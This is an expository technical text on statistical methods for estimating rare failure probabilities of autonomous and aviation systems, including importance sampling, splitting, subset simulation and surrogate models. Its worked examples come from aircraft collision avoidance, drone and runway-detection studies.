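All these methods need thousands of runs. If each run takes minutes, the tester can fit a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's result, and use it to decide which runs to make. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* repeatedly refits a probabilistic surrogate and uses it to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the failure probability. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006) had already built each round's proposal from the previous round's results in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around those results.

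Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, combine a surrogate model with adaptive importance sampling. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested input. From these they compute the probability $\pi(x)$ that input $x$ leads to failure. The target for the proposal is proportional to $p(x)\,\pi(x)^{0.97}$, which is the failure distribution with the surrogate's estimate in place of the true indicator. The exponent is slightly below 1 to keep some probability where the estimated chance of failure is small.

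To build the proposal, the method draws ten million inputs from the nominal distribution, weights them by $\pi(x)^{0.97}$ and applies kernel density estimation. It then mixes in a share of nominal samples that shrinks over time, runs the simulator on a batch of five new inputs and refits the surrogate. To compute the importance weights, it divides by the average density of all the proposals used so far. In SPAIS, one early failure with a weight near 1 can distort the estimate. Averaging prevents this because later proposals that target the same failure raise the average density there, which lowers its weight.

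The method needs few runs. For a loaded beam with four random inputs and a failure probability of 3.5 in 10,000, the estimate settled after about 75 runs. For a rotating shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, it took fewer than 100.

Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to the failure distribution, partly because the nominal samples eventually reach every region. A few hundred runs are too few to rely on this. Even if 500 runs were all drawn from the nominal distribution, the chance of hitting a failure region with a probability of one in 100,000 would be 0.5%. In practice, the surrogate has to predict such a region from nearby results.

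The most accurate of their estimates has two parts:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_q\big[w\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{surrogate fails}\}\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[w\,(\mathbb{1}\{\text{simulator fails}\} - \mathbb{1}\{\text{surrogate fails}\})\big]$$

The first part needs only the surrogate, so even a huge sample takes little computation. The second part is meant to correct the surrogate's errors using simulator runs. But Renganathan and Booth compute the correction from the same runs they used to fit the surrogate. A Gaussian process fitted to noise-free results matches the simulator exactly at those points, so the correction is essentially zero. The estimate then depends on the surrogate being right elsewhere. To measure the surrogate's errors, the tester would have to leave some runs out of the fit.

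DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a workflow with a separate certification stage. A surrogate helps find the likely failure region, importance sampling concentrates the tests there, and a statistical procedure then certifies the failure probability.

These surrogates work best with a handful of inputs. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that Gaussian processes and kernel density estimation scale poorly to many dimensions. They tested between two and five inputs, whereas the forty-step encounter has 40 disturbances and the F-16 problem has 1,200. A tester could still use a surrogate for an encounter described by a few numbers, such as the starting distance, the closing speed and a constant climb rate, but the estimate would cover only intruders whose climb rate stays constant.

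## What to do when the nominal density cannot be computed

The tables of an encounter model give the nominal densities used to compute the importance weight, but many other simulators produce realistic runs with no way to calculate how probable each one was.

A distribution can be easy to sample from even when its density is hard to evaluate. Suppose an intruder's climb rate depends on two random quantities, the pilot's reaction delay and a gust of wind. To sample a climb rate, the program draws a delay and a gust and computes the result. To evaluate the density at 1,500 feet per minute, the tester has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of delay and gust that produce that rate. This integral is manageable with two random quantities but not with hundreds.

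The same problem arises with learned traffic simulators, in which a neural network turns random numbers into the movements of the surrounding cars, and with large simulators that have many random draws buried in the code. *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility* (Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of drone traffic with 224 adjustable parameters and random customers, pilot delays, sensor errors and equipment failures. Replayed driving logs are more limited still. A tester can choose some logs more often than others and correct for it, because each of $n$ logs has probability $1/n$, but the logs give no probability for a cut-in slightly closer than the recorded ones.

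Random draws that the tester leaves alone cancel from the importance weight, so only the ones to be changed cause difficulty.

### Changing the random inputs

A simulator usually gets its randomness from a stream of numbers with a simple distribution, such as uniform or standard normal. If $u$ stands for all these numbers and $\tau = g(u)$ for the trajectory they produce, then

$$\mu = \int \mathbb{1}\{g(u)\text{ fails}\}\,p(u)\,du, \qquad w = \frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

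The tester can therefore change the distribution of $u$ and compute the weight from $u$ alone, without a formula for $g$ or the density of $\tau$. This works even if many inputs lead to the same trajectory. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) sets up tests of driving software this way, with a nominal distribution over the simulation's inputs, such as the weather and the driving policies of other cars.

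The tester must be able to replace individual random numbers, and a simulator that accepts only a seed does not allow this. Each number should also keep the same role from run to run. Some programs discard random numbers until they get an acceptable one, so changing one input can change the roles of all the later ones. For example, a number that set a pilot's delay in one run may set a gust in the next. The weights remain correct, but similar inputs no longer give similar trajectories, which makes a good proposal hard to find.

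### Sampling in the latent space of a generative model

If nobody can get at the simulator's random numbers, the tester can train a generative model on its output and use that model's inputs instead. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, use a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that turns standard normal numbers $u$ into realistic samples $x$ and can also run backwards. The space of the numbers $u$ is its *latent space*. The density of a sample is

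$$p(x) = \frac{p(u)}{|\det J(u)|}$$

where the determinant measures how much the flow stretches the space around $u$. It stretches the proposal by the same factor, so the weight is again $p(u)/q(u)$.

The flow provides a density for data that came without one. Kruse and colleagues also argue that its latent space is easier to search. In the original space, a region with almost no probability may separate two groups of failures, and a simple proposal wastes many samples there. In latent space, the nominal distribution is a single round cloud with no such gap.

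They trained flows on the outcomes of 100,000 runs of a wheeled robot, 500,000 runs of a racing car drifting round a corner, and a million runs of an F-16 recovering from a dive. For each system they chose two failure regions, such as F-16 outcomes with very high pitch or very low altitude, and enclosed points from each region in the smallest ellipsoid that would contain them. They then applied the cross-entropy method in both spaces. The errors below are averages over 100 trials, or 20 for the F-16. The last column gives the theoretical error of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples as the latent-space method.

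| System | Failure probability | Error in latent space | Error in original space | Samples, latent | Plain Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.72% | +46% | −92% | 6,600 | 14% |
| Racing car | 0.62% | −4% | −96% | 39,900 | 6% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | −61% | −100% | 400,000 | 2% |

Searching in latent space clearly worked better and took fewer samples. But these failures are not rare, and plain Monte Carlo would have been much more accurate on the robot and the F-16. The million F-16 training runs alone contain about 4,300 failures, enough to estimate the probability to within 1.5%.

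Some of the error probably comes from the ellipsoids, which include outcomes outside the true failure region. Kruse and colleagues suggest that ellipsoids fitted inside the region might give less conservative estimates. The flow also adds error, because the method estimates the flow's failure probability, not the simulator's. If the true probability is one in 100 million, a million training runs will almost certainly contain no failure, so the flow's density in the failure region is an extrapolation.

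### Estimating the density ratio

Sometimes a simulator has a setting that makes other drivers more aggressive, but nobody knows how the setting changes the density of their behaviour. The tester can still draw runs at the normal setting, which follow $p$, and at the aggressive setting, which follow $q$. The importance weight depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which a classifier can estimate from these runs.

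The tester makes equal numbers of runs at both settings and trains the classifier to tell them apart. For a given trajectory, the ideal classifier returns the probability $c$ that it came from the normal setting:

$$c(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\tau)+q(\tau)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c(\tau)}{1-c(\tau)} = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = w(\tau)$$

A real classifier is imperfect. If its weight for trajectory $\tau$ is $w(\tau)(1+e(\tau))$, the expected estimate is

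$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w\,(1+e)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{fails}\}\big] = \mu\,(1+\bar e)$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of $e$ over the failure distribution. More simulation runs do not remove this error, because it comes from the classifier. And the classifier has to be accurate among failures, where it has almost no nominal examples to learn from.

In the forty-step example with the mean push raised to 0.632, 10,000 runs from each distribution would include about 5,000 failures in the altered sample but on average only 0.3 in the nominal sample. The two samples overlap mainly where the pushes add up to about 12.6 and the weight is close to 1, so the classifier has to extrapolate from that region to estimate the weights of the failures.

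Suppose the estimated weight has the right form, in that its logarithm falls linearly with the sum, but the slope is 5% too steep. At a sum of 26.7, the average among failures in real operation, the weight is then 36% too small, while a slope 5% too shallow makes it 56% too large. Kruse and colleagues report that Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) get more accurate density ratios by first mapping both distributions into a shared latent space.

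### Reaching failure in stages

Another way to avoid the weight is to make failure common one stage at a time. Two aircraft cannot come within 500 feet of each other without first coming within a mile. If $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_m$ are increasingly dangerous events, each possible only if the one before it has happened, and $L_m$ is failure, then

$$\mu = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_m \mid L_{m-1})$$

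In subset simulation, the stage probabilities and their product all refer to the nominal distribution. Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, give the example of five stages with a probability of 0.1 each, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, or 5,000 in total, each stage has a relative error of 9.5% and the product has an error of about 21%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision. In practice the gain is smaller, because the runs in later stages are not independent.

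The difficulty is to sample from the nominal distribution given that a run has already reached stage $L_k$. *Splitting*, also called the *interacting particle system*, does this by copying runs. Stroeve and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Start a fixed number of runs, and stop each one when two aircraft first come within the first miss distance, or when time runs out.
2. Record the share of runs that reached that distance and save their complete states, including every aircraft, pilot, sensor and equipment failure.
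3. Copy the saved states at random until there are as many runs as before.
4. Continue each copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next distance or time runs out.
5. Repeat until the last stage, count the collisions there, and multiply the average number per run by the recorded shares.

The copies continue with the simulator's own random draws, so they follow the nominal distribution. The tester therefore needs no density or weight, but the simulator must be able to save its state and restart from it.

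Stroeve and colleagues applied this to air taxis flying between two suburbs of Paris. They used 5,000 runs of 12 simulated hours each, and three miss distances before collision. The probability per flight was 1 in 100 for reaching the first distance and 1 in 10,000 for a collision. Plain Monte Carlo could also have estimated these probabilities, since 5,000 complete runs contain about 360,000 flights.

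*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) measures how close each run comes to breaking a traffic rule. It discards the runs that do not come close enough, copies the others up to the moment they do, and simulates each copy onward from there. In a lane-change benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), splitting gave a collision probability of around one in 10 million, while plain Monte Carlo gave zero. The zero cannot confirm or refute the splitting estimate, because even a million plain runs would have only about a 10% chance of including a collision.

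Splitting works only if the copies can diverge after the split. If the starting conditions determine the whole run, every copy repeats the original. Mishra and colleagues point out that splitting then has no advantage over plain Monte Carlo.

Copying also cannot introduce a rare condition that none of the original runs contained, such as the loss of satellite navigation across a whole region. For such failures, Stroeve and colleagues run a separate simulation for each combination of working and failed systems. They multiply each result by the probability of that combination and add the products.

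### Splitting in simulated air traffic

The European research project iFly (2007–2011) tested splitting on a much harder problem, future air traffic in which aircraft keep themselves apart without controllers. *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) describes a simulation with 164 parameters and about $10^{110}$ combinations of discrete conditions, such as working and failed equipment. To keep rare equipment failures in the sample, Blom and Bakker merged these combinations into a few groups and maintained about 10,000 runs in each.

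For two aircraft flying head-on, this version of splitting estimated a probability as low as 1.4 in 10 billion after an hour on two computers. Blom and Bakker calculate that plain Monte Carlo would need 70 billion runs and about 30,000 hours to match that accuracy, so they put the speed-up at 30,000 times. The 70 billion runs would contain about ten such events, so the comparison assumes that the splitting estimate has an error of roughly 30%.

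The grouped version did not yet work for eight aircraft converging on one point, so the experiments used ordinary splitting, which did worse than plain Monte Carlo. Splitting stores the complete state of every run that reaches a stage, and memory limited each experiment to 15,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo also had 207 hours of computing time, compared with 7.5 for splitting. Repeating the splitting experiment more times would have narrowed the gap without needing more memory.

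In random traffic at three and six times the density of a busy sector in 2005, no splitting run brought two aircraft to within 2 nautical miles of each other. Blom and Bakker expected equipment failures to matter at some smaller distance, but they could not simulate encounters that close without the grouped version. iFly's *Publishable Final Activity Report* (2012) concludes that self-separation can safely handle very high traffic demand. The dense-traffic simulations support this for normal operation but do not estimate the collisions that rare equipment failures would cause.

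The choice of stages also depends on the system under test. In an earlier study of self-separating aircraft over the Mediterranean, the first stages were predicted conflicts up to eight minutes ahead. In iFly's design, the aircraft planned and broadcast conflict-free routes, so predicted conflicts were rare. Blom and Bakker instead used 13 stages based only on current distance.

The same change prevented the iFly project from using a method proposed by Prandini, Blom and Bakker (2011), which combines splitting with importance sampling. They proposed using the predicted probability of conflict to identify dangerous starting positions and choose them more often. For the Mediterranean design, they estimated that this could in theory give an additional speed-up of up to 15.6 times. In iFly's design, the predictions became much less useful for identifying dangerous starts.

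Even when the nominal density cannot be computed, the simulator still draws from the nominal distribution, so the estimate depends on it. If the simulated pilots react faster than real pilots, splitting accurately estimates the simulator's collision probability, which differs from the real one. Blom and Bakker tested how much such assumptions mattered by repeating the two-aircraft simulation with changed values, such as pilots who react twice as fast.

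### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck developed for structural failures in civil engineering, uses the same product of probabilities but changes the inputs of complete runs instead of copying runs partway through. It therefore also works when the starting conditions decide the outcome. The tester makes a set of runs, keeps the most dangerous tenth, and generates new runs by making small random changes to the inputs of those kept. A new run is acceptable only if it meets the danger threshold for that stage.

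With large samples, the forty-step example needs five stages:

| Stage | Sum of pushes must reach | Probability given the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 0.317 |

The product is 3.17 in 100,000, as before.

The random changes must preserve the nominal distribution among the runs beyond the threshold. A Metropolis–Hastings step, the accept-or-reject rule that SPAIS also uses, usually ensures this. If the change from $u$ to $u'$ is as likely as the reverse, and $u'$ is still beyond the threshold, the algorithm accepts $u'$ with probability $\min(1,\,p(u')/p(u))$. Subset simulation therefore usually needs the nominal density, but only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio.

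Some changes preserve the nominal distribution automatically. If the inputs are independent, the algorithm can redraw a few of them from the nominal distribution and accept the result whenever it is beyond the threshold. For a standard normal push $x$, it can also use $x' = 0.8x + 0.6z$, where $z$ is a new standard normal number. The new push has variance $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, so it is also standard normal. Both methods require only sampling the inputs.

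An introductory example by Mishra and colleagues shows what happens when the acceptance rule in subset simulation leaves out the nominal density. They draw points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and estimate how often a point lands in a distant circle. Plain Monte Carlo with 100,000 points gives 1.5 in 10,000. Their subset simulation gives 2 in 100, over 130 times as much, because its acceptance rule uses a normal density centred on the circle instead of the nominal one, which moves points into the circle far too often.

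They mainly apply the algorithm to a drone that must predict whether an approaching aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally. The drone estimates the intruder's position, speed and acceleration from noisy measurements, and the algorithm samples possible values and projects each one 20 seconds ahead. In one head-on pass with a lateral separation of 1,000 metres, five stages of 100 samples gave a conflict probability of 5.2 in 100,000. At that probability, 500 plain Monte Carlo samples would contain an average of 0.026 conflicts.

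Mishra and colleagues compared the precision of the two methods by running each 50 times on a longer encounter. With 10,000 samples, the estimates had a relative scatter of 48% for plain Monte Carlo and 4% for subset simulation. The paper gives the conflict probability as about 1 in 100, but a scatter of 48% for plain Monte Carlo corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10,000. For probabilities in this range, subset simulation would have a scatter of 6 to 11% even if the samples at every stage were independent, so the 4% is surprisingly low.

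Comparing scatter also cannot detect bias, because biased estimates can have a small scatter. The acceptance rule in this application includes the nominal density but multiplies it by a factor that favours smaller miss distances. This can raise the estimated probability of each later stage by up to 65%.

### Bridge sampling

Splitting and subset simulation use hard thresholds and discard runs that just miss them. *Bridge sampling* can use gradual stages instead. Stage $k$ multiplies the nominal density by a factor $h_k$, which is 1 for failing runs and smaller for runs further from failure. The factor for safe runs shrinks with each stage, so failures make up more of the sample.

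Let $Z_k$ be the average of $h_k$ over the nominal distribution. Bridge sampling estimates the ratio of neighbouring values from samples of both stages, for example with

$$\frac{Z_{k+1}}{Z_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_k\big[\sqrt{h_{k+1}/h_k}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k+1}\big[\sqrt{h_k/h_{k+1}}\,\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over runs from stage $k$. The first stage is the nominal distribution, for which $Z = 1$, so multiplying the ratios gives $Z$ for the last stage. Multiplying that by the share of failures in the last stage gives $\mu$. With hard thresholds, the formula reduces to the share of runs that pass from one stage to the next.

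The nominal density cancels from this ratio, but the tester still has to sample from every stage, and the Markov chain steps used to do so usually need the density. The ratio is also imprecise if neighbouring stages overlap too little. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly, Tedrake and Duchi, 2020) combines bridge sampling with a normalizing flow that transforms the space first. In 2025, Kruse and colleagues trained their flow once, before searching for failures, so a tester can reuse it when the failure condition changes.

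## Applying the method to aircraft collision avoidance and landing

Collision avoidance is one of the few applications in which the tester can simply look up the nominal density, because the tables of the encounter model contain it. A collision risk study can therefore use importance sampling in its plainest form. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how to do this with their correlated encounter model:

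1. Draw an encounter from the model, including the horizontal and vertical miss distances at closest approach.
2. Discard the two miss distances and draw new, mostly smaller ones from a proposal distribution.
3. Build the two tracks so that the aircraft would pass at these distances if nobody took avoiding action.
4. Simulate the encounter without the avoidance system, then again with it.
5. Give both results the same importance weight.
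6. Add up the weighted NMACs with the system and divide by the weighted NMACs without it.

Encounters usually start 40 seconds before closest approach. Slow-closing encounters start earlier, with both aircraft flying straight at constant speed, so that the system has time to react.

The last step gives the risk ratio:

$$\widehat{RR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, z_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_i w_i\, z_i^{\text{without}}}$$

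Here $z_i$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise, or a probability in between if the simulator accounts for altimeter error. The number of runs cancels. If all the weights were wrong by the same constant factor, that factor would cancel too.

Studies usually repeat this for different equipment, such as TCAS on one aircraft or on both. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it and 62 when both do. These factors are roughly the inverses of the risk ratios for version 7.1, which are 12.29% and 1.59%.

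The risk ratio is also useful when nobody knows how often encounters happen. *Encounter Models for Unconventional Aircraft* (Edwards, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) models gliders, balloons and similar aircraft from tracks that pilots chose to upload. These tracks record how gliders fly but not how many are in the air, so a tester can use the model to compute a risk ratio for glider encounters but not the number of NMACs per flight hour.

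### Changing only the miss distances

In most encounters the aircraft pass far apart, and no NMAC would occur with or without an avoidance system. Smaller miss distances remove most of this waste. They are also convenient to change, because no other variable in the encounter model's first network depends on them. The tester can draw the altitudes, speeds and vertical rates as usual, and their probabilities cancel from the weight. With $H$ for the horizontal miss distance and $V$ for the vertical one, this leaves

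$$w = \frac{p(V \mid \text{altitude layer, vertical rates})\; p(H \mid \text{altitude layer, speeds}, V)}{f(H)\,g(V)}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the two proposal densities. In their own version of this formula, Kochenderfer and colleagues leave $V$ out of the second factor. But the network in their parameter file has an arrow from the vertical to the horizontal miss distance, so a tester who uses that network has to include it.

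As an example for a TCAS study, they suggest drawing $H$ uniformly between 0 and 500 feet in 95% of encounters, and uniformly between 500 feet and 3 nautical miles in the rest. They draw $V$ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 feet, which puts 18% of encounters within 100 feet vertically. With these distributions, about 17% of encounters would end in an NMAC without an avoidance system.

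To illustrate the weights, suppose the encounter model gives a 6% probability to horizontal misses below 0.1 nautical miles, 20% to those between 0.1 and 0.5 nautical miles, and 6% to each 100-foot band of vertical miss distance up to 900 feet. The NMAC probability without a collision avoidance system is then about 3 in 1,000, as in the TCAS study by Espindle and colleagues.

| Planned miss distances | When an NMAC happens | Weight |
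|---|---|---|
| 200 feet horizontally, 50 feet vertically | unless the system prevents it | 0.017 |
| 200 feet horizontally, 600 feet vertically | if the system makes an aircraft climb or descend into the other | 0.052 |
| 0.3 nautical miles horizontally, 50 feet vertically | if the system turns an aircraft into the other | 9.7 |

With 500,000 encounters, this proposal would produce about 86,000 NMACs without the system. If TCAS fails to prevent 1.28% of them, about 1,100 remain, enough to estimate their probability to within 3%. A plain sample of the same size would contain about 19 such NMACs, giving an error of 23%. A plain sample would need about 58 times as many encounters to match the proposal's precision.

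The last row of the table shows why the proposal has to suit the system. TCAS only tells pilots to climb, descend or level off, so it rarely changes the horizontal miss distance, and the large weight rarely enters the sum. Avoidance systems for drones also issue turns. If such a system caused a single NMAC from a planned miss of 0.3 nautical miles, that run would add 1.9 in 100,000 to the estimate, about 40% of the NMAC probability that remains when both aircraft have TCAS. A study of a system that turns aircraft should therefore draw many more encounters with wide horizontal misses.

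A gain of 58 is also not enough for the rarest failures. At one NMAC per billion encounters, 10% precision would still take about 1.7 billion runs. Sampling smaller miss distances puts the aircraft in danger, but it does not make the intruder more likely to manoeuvre at the worst moment. For that, the proposal must also change the disturbances during the encounter, as SPAIS does.

Even a moderate speedup can make new analyses practical. Thipphavong, an engineer at NASA, used accelerated Monte Carlo to study AAC, a proposed next-generation system with some parts not yet deployed. Faster simulation made it practical to repeat the study with different assumptions about those parts and identify which were critical to safety.

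### Running the same encounters twice

Using the same encounters for the numerator and denominator of a risk ratio prevents either from containing more dangerous encounters by chance. For a good system, this reduces the variance of the risk ratio only slightly. The reduction is about 2.5% with the TCAS figures above, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few NMACs that happen with the system.

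One better reason for pairing the runs is that it is the only way to separate the NMACs the system causes from those it fails to prevent, as in the TCAS study.

Pairing also makes it much easier to compare two versions of the same logic. Suppose the old version leaves about 480 NMACs in ten million encounters, and the new version prevents ten of them but adds three others. With a separate plain sample of ten million encounters for each version, the difference would have a standard error of about 31, too large to detect the true difference of seven. Running both versions on the same encounters cancels the NMACs they share, so only the 13 encounters with different outcomes contribute to the standard error, which falls to 3.6.

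For this to work, the runs must share the intruder's manoeuvres and the sensor errors as well as the starting positions. When the tester compares two versions, the pilot's reaction delay should also be the same. Otherwise some encounters will end differently by luck, and the cancellation will be incomplete.

### One proposal for both halves

Katz and colleagues suggest fitting the proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method. In a risk study with paired runs, the tester must then decide which failures to fit it to.

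For an exponential proposal, the cross-entropy refit sets the mean to the weighted average among failing runs. In the example above, the NMACs without the system have vertical miss distances spread evenly between 0 and 100 feet, so the fitted mean would be 50 feet instead of 500. The smaller mean is more efficient for the runs without the system, but bad for the runs with it. If TCAS causes an NMAC in an encounter with a planned vertical miss of 600 feet, the vertical part of that encounter's weight would be about 4,900 instead of 1. The study would almost never draw such an encounter, so it would usually underestimate how many NMACs the system causes.

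The fit should therefore use mainly the runs with the system, which are also the ones that limit the precision of the ratio. A mixture of two proposals, one fitted to the runs with the system and the other to the runs without it, is even safer.

### Turning a search for failures into a proposal

The Lincoln proposal relies on engineers knowing that close passes are dangerous. To find dangers that nobody has thought of, a tester can start by searching for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, treats the search for the most likely failure as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner chooses the disturbances and needs only a few basic controls over the simulator.

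Such a search starts from a fixed state and finds a handful of failing trajectories, usually variations of a single trajectory. In 2023, Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA's Ames Research Center, extended the method in two steps to get a failure probability.

The first step is to train a *failure policy*, a rule that takes any state of the simulation and returns the disturbance most likely to lead to failure from there. At each step the learner receives the logarithm of the disturbance's nominal probability, which penalises implausible disturbances. It is also rewarded for moving closer to failure and receives a bonus for reaching it. Because the policy works from any starting state, it can learn several failure modes at once. For example, it can push an aircraft toward whichever side it is already drifting.

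Second, they build a proposal around the policy. At each step, the simulator draws a disturbance from the nominal distribution and, with 95% probability, adds the policy's disturbance to it. This is a defensive mixture, but the random choice is made anew at every step, so it does little to cap the importance weight of a whole run.

Lipkis and Agogino applied only the first step to ACAS sXu, the collision avoidance system for small drones. In their simulation, the drones are simple multirotors whose pilots follow each advisory after one second. A failure is a *small* NMAC, in which the drones come within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The learned policy produced a failure in 97% of runs.

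That figure is the success rate of the search, and Lipkis and Agogino do not give a failure probability for ACAS sXu. Such a probability would also be hard to compare with one for airliners, because the volume that defines a failure is much smaller. If aircraft passed each other at random, a small NMAC would be about 67 times rarer than an ordinary one.

### A landing in gusty wind

The test of the complete method used a much simpler problem, in which a small aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps. Its starting offset from the centre line has a standard deviation of 0.1, and at each step a gust moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 0.03. The landing fails if the aircraft ends up more than 1 unit from the centre line. The aircraft does not correct its path, so the exact failure probability, 4.02 in 10 trillion, is easy to calculate.

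After 25,000 training runs and ten million runs from the proposal, the estimate was 3.25 in 10 trillion, or 19% too low. This is close for an event that would occur on average once in 2.5 trillion runs of plain Monte Carlo. The stated standard error was 42% of the estimate, and Lipkis and Agogino suggest a larger sample to reduce it.

The true standard error is much larger than that, because the method changes how gusts are sampled but not how starting positions are sampled. Among landings that fail, the aircraft starts on average 0.54 from the centre line, which is more than five standard deviations out. Ten million ordinary starts contain on average only 0.8 at least this far out. Even with a perfect proposal for the gusts, the standard error would be about three times the failure probability. The estimate from the sample is smaller because the sample contains hardly any of these distant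 starts.

Getting the true error down to 10% this way would take about ten billion runs. Far fewer runs would be needed if the starting positions were also drawn from a wider distribution, with the ratio of their nominal density to the wider density included in the weight.

Lipkis and Agogino also report that the estimate is consistently too low if the policy has not finished learning. They add that the method gets worse as the number of steps grows, because the shifted nominal distribution approximates the failure distribution less well.

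### From importance sampling to Markov chains

Two years later, Lipkis and Agogino dropped importance sampling because the variance of the weights can become very large, or even infinite, when the proposal differs too much from the ideal. They kept the search but used its result as the starting point for a Markov chain that samples the failure distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Starting at a likely failure avoids the long initial phase before such a chain reaches one.

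To estimate the failure probability, the method uses a form of bridge sampling with infinitely many stages, one for each value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

$$q_\theta(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\delta(\tau)}{\ln\theta}\right), \qquad 0<\theta<1$$

Here $\delta(\tau)$ is the closest that the trajectory comes to failure, with zero meaning that it fails, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. When $\theta$ is near 0, the exponential is close to 1 and leaves the nominal distribution almost unchanged. As $\theta$ approaches 1, it suppresses every trajectory that does not fail. Adding up the small changes along the way gives the logarithm of the failure probability:

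$$\ln\mu = -\int_0^1 \frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[\delta(\tau)]}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}\,d\theta$$

The algorithm draws values of $\theta$ at random, runs a chain for each one and averages the results.

The first test was of a drone with a failed control system, whose altitude changes randomly by about 1 metre each second. Failure means losing 15 metres of altitude in five seconds, which has a true probability of 9.85 in a trillion. With 10,000 chains of 1,000 steps each, the method estimated $\ln\mu$ as −25.48, against a true value of −25.34, which makes the estimated probability 13% too low. The stated standard error of 0.575 corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so this run came closer to the true value than a typical run would.

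Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of $\ln\mu$ were on average 0.7 standard errors too high. Part of the reason is probably the factor $1/(\theta(\ln\theta)^2)$. It grows so fast near $\theta = 0$ that the average of its square is infinite, which makes the variance of this estimator infinite too. The rare draws of a tiny $\theta$ would lower the estimate a lot, but most experiments contain none. Drawing $\theta$ more often near 0 and correcting for it would help. This correction is also importance sampling, but in one dimension instead of hundreds.

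In the second test, the controller that keeps a hovering drone inside a square has a sign error, so it does nothing when the drone is close to one of the diagonals. Gusts seldom push the drone all the way along a diagonal, so ten million plain runs did not reveal the fault. The learner found it in about 10,000 runs. Lipkis and Agogino use this example only to generate failures, not to estimate their probability. Both tests are toy problems, and neither includes a real avoidance system.

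### A camera that looks for the runway

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* applies its surrogate method to a prototype neural network, meant for real aircraft, that finds the runway in camera images during an automatic landing. A failure is an image in which the network misses the runway.

The images come from a flight simulator. The nominal distribution covers only two variables, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The angle is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distance follows the right half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, so short distances are the most likely.

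In each of 333 rounds, the method chooses three new images for the network. The first is from a region where the surrogate is uncertain, the second is near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and the third is drawn at random from the predicted failures. The method uses the nominal density in all three choices, so the search concentrates on realistic approaches first.

The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images, but the estimated failure probability is 5.8 in 1,000. The estimate settled after just over 400 images. A plain sample of 999 images would have contained about six failures, and its estimate would have had an error of about 41%.

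The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 evaluations, its error was below 1% on all three. On one of them, the same surrogate had errors of 26 to 58% when the points came from a grid or other standard sampling schemes. The method's accuracy also depends on combining the three kinds of choice. On a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 evaluations, the full method had an error of 3.6%, compared with 94% when it only refined known boundaries.

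The final estimate for the runway detector sums the nominal density over the points of a 500-by-500 grid where the surrogate predicts failure. Such a grid is practical only with very few inputs. The inputs do not include weather, time of day or the choice of airport, so the estimate does not cover how these vary. Failures are also not very rare, so plain Monte Carlo would reach 10% precision with about 17,000 images, which may be feasible for a system that needs only one image per run.

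The probability is per image, and converting it to a probability per landing is not simple. The camera takes many images on each approach, and an aircraft that comes in at an unusual angle will probably keep that angle for a while. Misses are therefore likely to come in long runs on a few landings, which is more dangerous than the same number of misses spread over many landings.

In 2023, the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside DO-178C, the usual software standard. The estimated failure probability depends heavily on the nominal trajectory distribution, so the paper recommends learning that distribution from recorded flights.

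### How the risk ratio enters the standards

Aviation regulators have used simulated collision risk for decades. In the 1980s and 1990s, several organisations tested TCAS on millions of simulated encounters. According to Edwards and colleagues, this work led to its certification and to the US requirement for large airliners to carry it. EUROCONTROL and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ran similar studies for the European and worldwide requirements. *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes extensive use of such simulations by regulators and standards bodies.

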